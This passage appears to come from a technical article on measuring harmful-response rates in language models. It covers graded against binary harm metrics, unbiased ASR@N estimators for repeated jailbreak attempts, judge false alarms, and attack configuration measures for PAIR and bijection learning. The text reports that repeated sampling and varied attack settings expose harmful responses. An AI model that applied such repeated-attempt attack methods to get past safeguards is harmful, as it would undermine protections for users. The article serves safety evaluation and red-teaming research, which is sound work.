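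$$n^* = \frac{\rho_B^2 k_A - \rho_A^2 k_B}{\rho_A^2 - \rho_B^2} = \frac{0.49 \times 400 - 0.9025 \times 25}{0.9025 - 0.49} \approx 420$$

If the numerator of this fraction is negative, A is better at every sample size. The company's sample of 500 prompts is just past the crossover, so the choice between the metrics hardly affects the ranking. The company might still prefer the binary label because it can compare the label with a limit.

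The crossover depends heavily on how much the models differ. If their spread on both metrics were three times as wide, both variance ratios would fall by a factor of nine, and the binary label would be better from about 47 prompts. If the spread were half as wide, the graded score would be better until about 1,700 prompts. The second case applies to leading models with similar safety records. Giving every model the same prompts lowers both ratios somewhat.

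Sampling ten responses per prompt also makes the binary label less noisy. It reduces the variance of each prompt's score from 0.0475 to 0.0133, which lowers the ratio from $400/n$ to $112/n$. A probability-based score has no response noise, so its ratio stays at $25/n$, and the crossover falls to about 78 prompts. The choice of metric therefore depends on the number of responses per prompt as well as the number of prompts.

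### The test on 307 product experiments

Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their method on 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system, each with roughly one million to 100 million users. They combined three candidate surrogates into a weighted average, choosing the weights that gave the highest expected quality. They estimated the noise-free correlations, which can't be observed directly, with a model that treats the variation between experiments as the sum of true variation and a known amount of sampling noise. They fitted the weights on three-quarters of the experiments at a time and scored them on the remaining quarter.

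| Metric | Share of experiments with a significant result | Proxy score | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weighted average | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Weighted average from an earlier method | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Surrogate 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Surrogate 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Surrogate 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The proxy score is the number of experiments in which the surrogate and the long-term outcome both moved significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they moved in opposite directions, rescaled. Surrogates 1 and 2 resemble metrics A and B. Surrogate 1 rarely detected a change but had a high proxy score, while surrogate 2 detected changes six times as often but had a much lower score.

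The new average had the best proxy score, although the method doesn't optimize that score directly. Its advantage over the earlier method is modest, and the comparison uses a noisy measurement of the long-term outcome. The test also supports the crossover only indirectly. Tripuraneni and colleagues show the best weights moving towards noisier, better-aligned surrogates as experiments grow, but they calculated this from the fitted model for a hypothetical new experiment.

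### Evidence from capability benchmarks

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) studied a similar tradeoff in language models. Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets, see which model scores best on a benchmark, and train a large model on that model's dataset. This only works if the benchmark ranks the small models in the same order as large models trained on the same datasets.

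They define a benchmark's *signal* as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. *Noise* is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), again divided by the average. The *signal-to-noise ratio* is signal divided by noise. It is roughly the square root of the inverse of the variance ratio above, except that it uses the full range of scores instead of their standard deviation.

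The study covers 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, and 465 models and checkpoints with up to 32 billion parameters. For the main test, Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 datasets at several sizes. They compared the ranking of the small models, which had 60 to 750 million parameters, with the ranking of models that had about one billion. Across benchmarks, decision accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio, but little correlation with signal alone or noise alone.

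The correlation of 0.79 is probably a little high. Heineman and colleagues tried more than 20 definitions of signal and kept the one that best predicted decision accuracy on the same data. An appendix also reports that this definition explains 57% of the variance, compared with 63% in the main text, which would lower the correlation to about 0.75. But choosing the best definition can't account for much of the result, because the runner-up, the standard deviation divided by the mean, did almost as well.

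They then replaced each benchmark's usual score with *bits-per-byte*, a probability-based score. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This table shows some of the results for 150-million-parameter models used to predict the ranking at one billion:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte |
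|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (code) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| Average score over all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Decision accuracy rose on 25 of the 30 benchmarks, stayed the same on two and fell on three. The largest gains came on mathematics and code, where small models solve so few problems that the usual score barely separates them. A binary harm label also barely separates very safe models, because so few of their responses are harmful.

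Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy by applying one score to both the small and the large models. Their bits-per-byte figures therefore appear to measure how well bits-per-byte in small models predicts bits-per-byte in large ones, though they don't say so explicitly. The reported gains don't show that bits-per-byte predicts the usual score better. In terms of the formula, they reduced the noise but didn't measure the noise-free correlation with the outcome developers ultimately want, and a score could be stable across model sizes but still rank models by the wrong quality.

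The results are also hard to apply to safety because they concern noise between checkpoints. A developer comparing datasets wants to average over checkpoints, because the last one may be unusually good or bad by chance. An evaluator testing a released model wants the harmful-response rate of that exact checkpoint, so its difference from the previous checkpoint isn't noise. Checkpoint noise also may not shrink as a benchmark grows. On a set of about 33,000 machine-generated questions, the signal-to-noise ratio improved little beyond about 2,000 questions. A 1,000-question sample of ARC Easy gave higher decision accuracy than the full MMLU, which has more than ten times as many questions.

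To support a probability-based safety score, a study would have to test it on safety prompts. The study would need to show that the score ranks models in the same order as their harmful-response rates, using a sample large enough to estimate those rates precisely.

### Blending a surrogate with the target

An evaluator who has both a binary and a graded score doesn't have to choose. The best weights follow from the same quantities as the crossover. Suppose that the noise-free versions of A and B have a correlation of 0.665 with each other, which is the product of 0.95 and 0.70, and that their errors are independent. With both scores rescaled to the same spread between models, the weights that maximise quality are:

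| Prompts | Weight on A | Weight on B | Quality of the blend | Quality of the better single metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 46% | 54% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 5,000 | 80% | 20% | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The blend helps most near the crossover, where neither metric is clearly better. At 500 prompts, it would order 80% of pairs correctly instead of 75%.

Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works out the weights for a company that observes both a surrogate and a noisy measurement of the target, and launches a change if the blend is significantly above zero. For sufficiently large experiments, the best weights are approximately proportional to

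$$\left(\Sigma + (1+z^2)\frac{2\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the true effects, $\Omega$ is the covariance matrix of the noise from one user, and $\Gamma$ is the covariance of each metric's true effect with that of the target. The number of users in each group is $n$, and $z$ is the significance threshold. Noisy metrics get less weight, and a stricter threshold reduces it further. Setting $z$ to zero gives the weights that maximise quality, which suit a ranking because a ranking has no threshold. In an infinitely large experiment, the noise term disappears and the target gets all the weight.

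Chou applied this to 15 A/B tests at Netflix, using clicks as the surrogate for plays. The estimated effects on clicks varied about 12 times as much as their standard error, while the effects on plays varied only twice as much as theirs. With fewer than about two million users per group, the best blend used clicks alone. At five million, the typical size, clicks had 52% of the weight, and at 25 million only about 10%. Chou estimated that the blend did better than either metric alone across the range of sample sizes in the data.

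In simulations, Chou also found that the surrogate-only rule wrongly approved changes with no true effect on the target more often as the experiment grew, unless the two metrics were perfectly aligned. A larger experiment detects smaller effects on the surrogate, including effects unrelated to the target. The blend made this error less often in larger experiments, as its weight moved to the target.

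The same thing would happen with metric B. If we tested pairs of models with identical harmful-response rates for a difference in graded score at the usual 5% level, we would find a significant difference in 26% of pairs with 100 prompts, 56% with 500 and 85% with 5,000. Most of these differences would be real, but they would come from partial answers. Even with metric A, the share of pairs with a significant difference would rise from 5% at 100 prompts to 19% at 5,000, because the metric's noise-free correlation is slightly below 1.

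### When both scores come from the same responses

The calculation for the blend in the illustration used independent errors, but the errors are unlikely to be independent if the binary and graded scores come from the same responses. A response that happens to be harmful raises both scores without any change in the model. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best blend at 500 prompts has a quality of 0.79 instead of 0.81, because the two scores share some of their noise.

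Shared errors cause more trouble when an evaluator measures how good a surrogate is. The observed covariance between two scores is the covariance of the true scores plus that of the errors. Suppose reviewers label 100 responses from each model, and the evaluator correlates these labels with the graded score across models. With the variance ratios of A and B and a noise-free correlation of 0.70, the observed correlation would average about 0.28 if the two scores came from separate prompts. If they came from the same responses, with an error correlation of 0.5, it would average about 0.48, and the increase would be due entirely to the shared errors. Tripuraneni and colleagues found error correlations of about 0.6 between many of their surrogates and the long-term outcome.

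The direct remedy is to measure the two scores on separate halves of the data. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) did this with the customers in 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando, taking the surrogate's effect from one half and the target's effect from the other. An evaluator can split the prompts the same way. Drawing a second response to each prompt instead removes only part of the shared error, because both responses depend on the same prompt. That is enough if the evaluator only cares about performance on those prompts.

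An alternative is to estimate the covariance of the errors and subtract it. Provenzano accepts that this gives a better estimate of the true covariance, but found that it can make the ranking of candidate surrogates worse. Suppose two candidates have true covariances with the target of 1.0 and 0.8, and error covariances of 1.0 and 0.4, so the observed covariances are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the error covariances recovers the true values, but it shrinks the gap between the candidates from 0.8 to 0.2 while the noise from having few experiments stays the same. The corrected ranking therefore needs sixteen times as many experiments to be as reliable as the uncorrected one.

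This depends on the better surrogate also having the larger shared error, as it tended to at Zalando. Across all 69 candidates, the error correlation and the agreement measured on separate halves had a rank correlation of 0.69. But most candidates were combinations of the same 14 metrics, and for those 14 alone the rank correlation was 0.50, with an interval that included zero. In simulations based on the Zalando data, the uncorrected correlation ordered 82% of candidate pairs correctly, compared with 85% for a mild correction that kept the shared error and 64% for one that removed it completely. When Provenzano set the shared error to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected correlation fell to 60% and most corrections did better.

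On a safety benchmark, the shared error might not favour the better surrogate. This error is large when two scores agree on individual responses. In the first example, the graded and binary scores agree on every response that fully refuses or fully helps, but they put X and Z in opposite orders. Using separate prompts for validation is therefore safer, even though it leaves less data for each score.

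The same precaution applies when an evaluator tests a chosen surrogate on new data. Provenzano scored each way of ranking surrogates by how well its ranking predicted the benefit of decisions in held-out experiments. The uncorrected correlation scored 0.25 when the decision and its benefit came from different customers, and 0.56 when they came from the same ones.

### Whether new models resemble past ones

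To compute a crossover, an evaluator needs estimates of the noise-free correlations and the spread between models, and these have to come from models already tested. Like Chou, Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the effects in old and new experiments are independent draws from one distribution. They call this assumption strong but report no significant evidence against it in their own data. They also warn that their method may do poorly where conditions change quickly.

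Product experiments are a favourable case because a company may test hundreds of small changes to one product. Even so, Provenzano's results were not fully stable. Methods that kept the shared error still had an advantage on a random half of the experiments, but the order of those methods changed when Provenzano ranked surrogates in one product area and scored them in another.

Language models change more between generations. In Heineman and colleagues' data, the signal-to-noise ratio of SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, fell from 8.7 among models of about 1.5 billion parameters to 2.0 among those of about 32 billion, because the test had become too easy to separate the larger models. The ratio rose from 0.9 to 4.3 on a 500-problem version of Minerva MATH, which had been too hard for the small models.

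A similar change would reverse the choice in the illustration. If a new generation of models had half the spread in both scores, the binary label's quality at 500 prompts would drop from 0.71 to 0.46, while the graded score's would drop only from 0.68 to 0.64. The noise-free correlation can change too. If developers trained models to give cautious partial answers where older ones refused, more models would resemble Z, and the graded score would follow the harmful-response rate less closely. At a noise-free correlation of 0.30, metric B would be better only below about 17 prompts.

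The estimates are also very imprecise when there are few past models. A correlation of 0.70 across twelve models has a 95% interval from about 0.21 to 0.91, even if every score is free of noise and the models are unrelated. The binary label would be better at any sample size if the true correlation were 0.21, but the graded score would be better up to about 4,000 prompts if it were 0.91. Models from one developer often share data and training methods, which widens the interval further.

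An evaluator can partly guard against this problem by estimating these quantities on older models, then checking the resulting choice of metric on newer models or on those of a developer left out of the estimates. The binary label is less vulnerable because its noise-free correlation falls short of 1 mainly due to the judge's mistakes, which the evaluator can measure on the new models by having people relabel some of the responses.

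## Scoring repeated attempts at the same prompt

Averaging ten responses to each prompt makes the binary label much less noisy. But someone who sends a chat assistant the same harmful request ten times needs only one harmful response. An evaluator worried about such users needs to measure how often at least one of the ten responses is harmful, instead of averaging them.

### The average, any and all rules

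Suppose a model gives a harmful response to a prompt with probability $\theta$, and the evaluator makes $N$ independent attempts.

| Rule | Score for the prompt | Expected score | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Share of responses that are harmful | $\theta$ | How often a single request gets a harmful response |
| Any (ASR@N) | 1 if at least one response is harmful | $1-(1-\theta)^N$ | How often a user who tries $N$ times gets one |
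| All | 1 if every response is harmful | $\theta^N$ | How often the model fails every time |

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compare the same rules for AI agents that carry out tasks. An agent's success is desirable, so the any rule is lenient and the all rule is the strict test of reliability. For harmful responses, the any rule (ASR@N) is the strict test, because a model is reliably safe on a prompt only if no attempt gets a harmful response. The all rule identifies the prompts on which a model fails consistently, and these failures are the easiest for a developer to reproduce. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) defines a rule in between, which requires a chosen share of the attempts to succeed. It becomes the any rule as that share approaches zero and the all rule at 100%.

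The company in the running example defined its target as one attempt at a request, so the average fits. ASR@N would suit a claim about persistent users, but the company would have to choose $N$ in advance, because any prompt with a rate above zero will get a harmful response given enough attempts.

### Different risks behind the same average

These three invented models all have a harmful-response rate of 5%:

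| Rates across prompts | Average | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | All of 3 attempts harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every prompt | 5% | 40% | 99% | 0.01% |
| Beta(0.2, 3.8) distribution | 5% | 24% | 49% | 0.4% |
| 100% on one prompt in twenty, 0% on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The Beta distribution in the middle row has a variance of 0.0095, the prompt noise used in the 500-prompt illustration. More than half of its prompts have a rate below 1%, and about a third have a rate below 0.1%. Ten attempts at one of these prompts rarely produce the behavior being measured, and a few prompts with high rates account for most of the average rate.

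For a given average, ASR@N is highest when every prompt has the same rate. Putting the benchmark's average of 5% into $1-(1-\theta)^{10}$ therefore overstates ASR@10 whenever the rates differ. Models can also rank differently on average ASR and ASR@10. A model that always fails on 8% of prompts and never on the others has a worse average than the model in the top row, but its ASR@10 is only 8%, compared with 40%.

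### Estimating ASR@N from stored responses

The obvious way to measure ASR@10 is to collect ten responses per prompt and check whether any is harmful. If the evaluator has stored $M$ responses to a prompt, with $M$ at least $N$, and $k$ of them are harmful, a better estimator is

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N} = 1 - \frac{\binom{M-k}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}$$

averaged over prompts. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $N$ stored responses that contain no harmful one. With 20 responses of which two are harmful, it is $(10 \times 9)/(20 \times 19)$, or 24%, so the estimate of ASR@10 is 76%. Chen and colleagues introduced the formula in 2021 to test Codex, a model that writes code, where the measure is called pass@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that it is unbiased by writing it as an average over these sets. Each set is equivalent to $N$ fresh attempts, so the average has the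 right expected value. The same reasoning gives $\binom{k}{N}/\binom{M}{N}$ for the all rule.

Substituting the observed rate $k/M$ for $\theta$ in $1-(1-\theta)^N$ underestimates ASR@N on average when $N > 1$. With ten stored responses and a true rate of 5%, the average estimate of ASR@10 is 28%, while the correct value is 40%. A prompt with one harmful response in ten should score 1, but it gets 0.65 under this method.

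The unbiased estimator is noisiest when $M$ equals $N$, because there is only one set of $N$ responses and each prompt scores 0 or 1. For a prompt with a 5% rate, the standard deviation of the ASR@10 estimate is 49 percentage points with 10 stored responses, 33 with 20 and 22 with 40. Twenty responses contain 184,756 sets of ten, but these overlap heavily, so they reduce the noise far less than the same number of independent sets would. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends storing two to four times as many responses as $N$.

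That advice suits a fixed list of prompts. When the prompts are a sample from a larger population, adding prompts again reduces the standard error more than adding responses per prompt. In the 500-prompt illustration with Beta-distributed rates, ten responses per prompt give ASR@10 a standard error of 1.91 points. Twenty per prompt would lower it to 1.65, and even unlimited responses would lower it only to 1.43. Ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts would lower it to 1.35.

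The formula treats every set of stored responses as equally likely, which is only right if the attempts are independent draws from the same distribution. If a service caches its reply and returns it ten times, the ten responses are one draw, and the estimate of ASR@10 averages 5% instead of 40%. The formula also fails if each attempt builds on the previous one, because later attempts may succeed more often than earlier ones. In that case, the evaluator should treat a whole sequence of $N$ attempts as one trial. An evaluator who stops at the first harmful response still learns whether one appeared within $N$ attempts, but has no fixed $M$ to put into the formula. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes another mistake, from code testing, of counting the test cases run on one program as separate attempts at writing it.

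### Predicting many attempts from few

No unbiased estimator exists when $N$ is larger than $M$, so measuring ASR@1000 directly on 500 prompts would take at least 500,000 responses per model. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts ASR@1000 from about 100 attempts per prompt by assuming that the prompts' success rates follow a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution.

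With $n$ attempts at each of $K$ prompts and $k_i$ harmful responses to prompt $i$, they choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that maximise the likelihood of these counts, which is proportional to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{B(\alpha+k_i,\; \beta+n-k_i)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This Beta-Binomial likelihood allows for the noise in each count, whereas fitting a Beta distribution to the observed rates would treat them as exact. Under the fitted distribution, the share of prompts that have produced no harmful response after $N$ attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. The preferred estimator, which they call anchored, starts from the ASR measured at $n$ attempts and extends it at that pace:

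$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N} = 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

In the Beta(0.2, 3.8) illustration, 50.5% of prompts have produced no harmful response after 100 attempts. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies this share by $10^{-0.2}$, or 0.63, which leaves 32% and gives an ASR@1000 of 68%. Extrapolating from each prompt's observed rate would instead give about 49%, because it assigns a rate of zero to every prompt with no harmful response in the first 100 attempts.

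Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. For each request in each combination, they collected 10,000 responses to establish the true ASR@1000, then predicted it from 100 of those responses, drawn at random. The mean absolute error was 1.66 points, against 12.04 for the shortcut. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for the method, but the twelve errors listed in the results average 1.66.) The error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request and 1.3 with 200.

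The largest error was 6 points, with a predicted rate of 82.5% against an actual rate of 88.6%. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, which is the dangerous direction for a safety claim because it understates the risk. Single-attempt results are also a poor guide to results over many attempts. Of two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, the one with the lower ASR@1 had the higher success rate at 15 attempts.

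The prediction depends on the low end of the distribution, where a small sample is least informative. The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations. The paper attributes the three failures to borderline results or too many requests with observed rates near 0 or 1. A Beta distribution also gives every prompt a rate above zero, so the predicted ASR approaches 100% as attempts increase. If a model always refuses some requests, the true curve levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues offer a version with a share $\pi$ of such requests, but 100 attempts can hardly distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of one in 10,000. The true ASR@1000 was above 70% in all 12 combinations, so their test contains no case in which the model refused most requests in all 1,000 attempts. The method also assumes independent attempts and binary labels.

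Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had already fitted a Beta-Binomial model to this problem in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, instead of following the common practice of drawing a straight line through early results on logarithmic axes. The points used to fit such a line come from the same responses and differ in precision, and the relationship may only become straight at values of $N$ beyond the data. Kazdan and colleagues also suggest giving more attempts to the prompts that rarely succeed. This helped in simulations, but they found it hard to isolate the benefit on real data.

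### Judge errors accumulate under the any rule

The any rule gives a judge $N$ chances to raise a false alarm. At a specificity of 95%, ten safe responses produce at least one harmful label with probability $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A perfectly safe model scored by this judge would then have the same ASR@10 as a model that responds harmfully 5% of the time on every prompt and is scored by a perfect judge.

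The judge in the running example adds only 1.4 points to the average, but with Beta-distributed rates it raises ASR@10 from 24% to 37%. Under the "all" rule, the errors that accumulate are harmful responses the judge misses. If a model responds harmfully every time, this judge, with 90% sensitivity, labels all ten responses harmful only 35% of the time.

These figures assume that the judge errs independently on each response. If it always flags safe responses to the same 5% of prompts as unsafe, and no others, the false-alarm rate is 5% for any number of attempts. Real judges probably fall between these two cases. If errors are independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of safe prompts requires a specificity of 99.5% at ten attempts and 99.95% at 100.

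Judges can be much worse than that on difficult material. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its ensemble of judges flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. If errors were independent, at least one of ten safe responses would be flagged 99% of the time. The benchmark's developers advise against reading its unsafe-response rates as precise estimates, and grade each system against a fixed reference instead.

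An October 2026 study shows how much the evaluator matters under repetition. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. They counted a request as successful if the evaluation procedure accepted at least one response or the response it selected as most promising:

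| Evaluator | Success rate, one response | Success rate, 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (no listed refusal phrase) | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 model with written criteria for useful harmful help | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | not reported | about 42% |

Every request drew at least one response without a standard refusal phrase, but some of those responses were incoherent. The drop from 100% to 50% is far too large to be sampling noise on 50 requests, but differences in the judges' accuracy may not fully explain it, because the procedures also selected responses differently. The manual figure relies on one author's judgement, nobody had validated the Qwen3 evaluator for this use, and the experiment ran only once. Still, if the manual review is roughly right, repetition alone exposed real failures that did not appear in single responses.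 A failure rate of about 0.5% per response would be enough to reach 42% in 100 attempts.

The main part of the study tested eight attacks on three models. One attack ranked first under keyword matching, with an average of 96.0%, and last under the Qwen3 evaluator, with an average of 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the attack's 50 final responses merely restated the request.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that false alarms can also change which attack appears strongest. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw success rate had the lowest rate after correction for the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that success rates over repeated attempts often stay high after such a correction. The findings may differ partly because multiplying the success rate by precision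 treats each request as if it had one flagged response, whereas the second paper estimated the chance that at least one of several flagged responses was really harmful. If precision is 50% and errors are independent, that chance is 88% for three flagged responses. An evaluator should therefore keep collecting responses after the first flag, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) proposed applying the all rule to the judge's verdicts, counting an attack prompt as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts out of ten. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points compared with one verdict, although their evaluation set had only ten prompts. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, the extra verdicts changed nothing. Repeated verdicts can remove a judge's random errors, but a response that the judge misreads as harmful every time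 will still count as a successful attack.

### Variation across test configurations

Attempts can also differ in their settings. Many attacks have adjustable parameters, and papers often report only the success rate of the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additions. The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM) is the relative gap between the best configuration and the average one:

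$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

*Union Coverage* is the share of prompts that draw an unsafe response under at least one configuration, which makes it an any rule over configurations. Maple and colleagues computed both for two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 HarmBench prompts:

| Attack and target model | Configurations | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
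|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Maple and colleagues argue that different configurations succeed on different prompts, so a developer who fixes only the failures found by the best configuration leaves other failures unfixed. This is their reply to the objection that the best configuration's success rate is the one that matters because an attacker will use that configuration.

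VSM depends heavily on which configurations the evaluator includes. In the bijection-learning test on Mistral-7B, most of the 36 configurations hardly worked. If the evaluator had kept only the six with the most effective value of one parameter, the VSM would have been 0.19 instead of 0.80, while Union Coverage would have fallen only to 95%. Two attacks' VSMs are therefore comparable only if evaluators chose both sets of configurations by the same principle.

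Union Coverage also mixes the effect of the settings with sampling noise. If nine configurations were identical and each had the Beta-distributed rates of the illustration, each would score about 5% and their union would still reach 23%. In the bijection-learning tests, each configuration produced one response per prompt, so the results can't separate the two effects. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), which compares debugging interfaces for AI agents, offers an estimator that helps. With $n$ independent runs of each configuration, of which $c_m$ succeed under configuration $m$, the chance that at least one run succeeds when each configuration gets a single run is

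$$1 - \prod_{m}\left(1 - \frac{c_m}{n}\right)$$

The evaluator can average this over prompts and compare the result with the best configuration's ASR@N for the same number of attempts. The evaluator can conclude that the configurations expose different prompts only if the average is higher.

False alarms also accumulate across configurations. A judge with 98% specificity and independent errors would flag 52% of safe prompts at least once in 36 configurations. That probably didn't happen in these tests, since 24 of the 36 bijection-learning configurations scored 0% on both Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.1 8B. The judge raised no false alarms in those 2,400 responses from each model, although they may have been easy to grade.

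Maple and colleagues argue that the measures cost little, because researchers have often run many configurations already and need only report all of those, rather than test every possible one. For an evaluator starting from nothing, the cost is considerable, since running 36 configurations on the illustrative benchmark would take 216,000 responses for twelve models instead of 6,000. Maple and colleagues themselves left out closed frontier models because of the expense.

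Estimating only the average over configurations takes no extra responses, because an evaluator can assign each prompt one configuration at random. Union Coverage requires running every configuration on every prompt, which takes 18,000 responses for one model. It is therefore better suited to a developer looking for failures to fix in a single model than to a company choosing among twelve models.

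## Correcting scores from an imperfect automated judge

An evaluator who has human labels for some responses can estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust the score. The adjustment reduces bias but adds noise, because a small set of human labels gives only a rough estimate of the judge's errors. With too few labels, the adjusted score can be further from the truth than the unadjusted score.

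### The raw rate and two corrections

Let $\theta$ be a model's true harmful-response rate, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The expected share of harmful labels, which includes safe responses flagged by mistake, is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The *raw rate* $\hat{p}$ is the share of harmful labels among $n$ responses. Its bias is $p-\theta$ and its variance is $p(1-p)/n$.

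The *Rogan-Gladen correction* solves this equation for $\theta$ and puts in estimates of the other quantities:

$$\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}$$

Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. The evaluator needs a *calibration sample*, a set of responses with both human and judge labels. If it contains $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ safe responses, the variance is approximately

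$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right], \qquad J = q_0+q_1-1$$

The first term comes from the test sample and the other two from the calibration sample. $J$, called Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance, so a poor judge inflates all three terms.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) skips sensitivity and specificity. The bias of the raw rate is the judge's average error, so the evaluator measures that error on $m$ human-labelled responses and subtracts it:

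$$\hat\theta_{PPI} = \hat p - \bar e, \qquad \bar e = \frac{e_1 + \dots + e_m}{m}$$

Here $e_j$ is the judge's label on response $j$ minus the human one, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. Each error is −1, 0 or 1, so its average square is $d$, the share of responses that the judge mislabels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the resulting variance:

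$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - (p-\theta)^2}{m}$$

These formulas apply to single responses. False alarms accumulate under ASR@N, so the evaluator needs the judge's error rates for whole sets of attempts.

### When the correction makes the estimate worse

Suppose the judge in the illustration has a sensitivity of 90% but a specificity of only 95%. For a model with a true rate of 5%, the expected raw rate is 9.25%. With 500 responses, the raw rate's root mean squared error is 4.4 points, nearly all of it bias. The Rogan-Gladen correction removes that bias, but its error depends on the size of the calibration sample:

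| Calibration labels in each class | Error of the raw rate, in points | Error of the Rogan-Gladen correction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 34 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| No limit | 4.4 | 1.5 |

Correcting the rate is better than leaving it uncorrected only with more than about 34 labels in each class. With 25 per class, about 90% of the corrected rate's variance comes from the estimate of specificity. There is a 28% chance that the judge flags none of the 25 safe responses, in which case the evaluator estimates a specificity of 100% and reports a rate of around 10%. If the judge flags three, the corrected rate is negative.

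Epidemiologists have long known about this problem. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Greiner showed in 2003 that the corrected rate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw one.

Replacing negative estimates with zero, as Lee and colleagues' code does, reduces the error at 25 labels to about 4.0 points and lowers the crossover to about 16 labels. But roughly one run in six would then give a rate of exactly zero for a model that responds harmfully 5% of the time. Before a release decision, that mistake could do more damage than a consistent overestimate.

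The usual interval also fails when the judge makes no mistakes on the calibration sample, because the formula then treats the judge's error rates as known. A judge with 98% specificity makes no mistakes on 36% of samples of 50 safe responses. Lee and colleagues therefore add one correct and one incorrect label to each class before computing the interval, which turns 50 out of 50 into 51 out of 52.

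### Where to spend human labels

When harm rates are low, the evaluator should use most of the labels on safe responses, because the judge's errors on these distort the score most. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few responses of each kind first, then dividing the remaining labels according to the judge's apparent error rates. In the example with 95% specificity, labelling 93 safe and 7 harmful responses gives an error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.8 points for labelling 50 of each.

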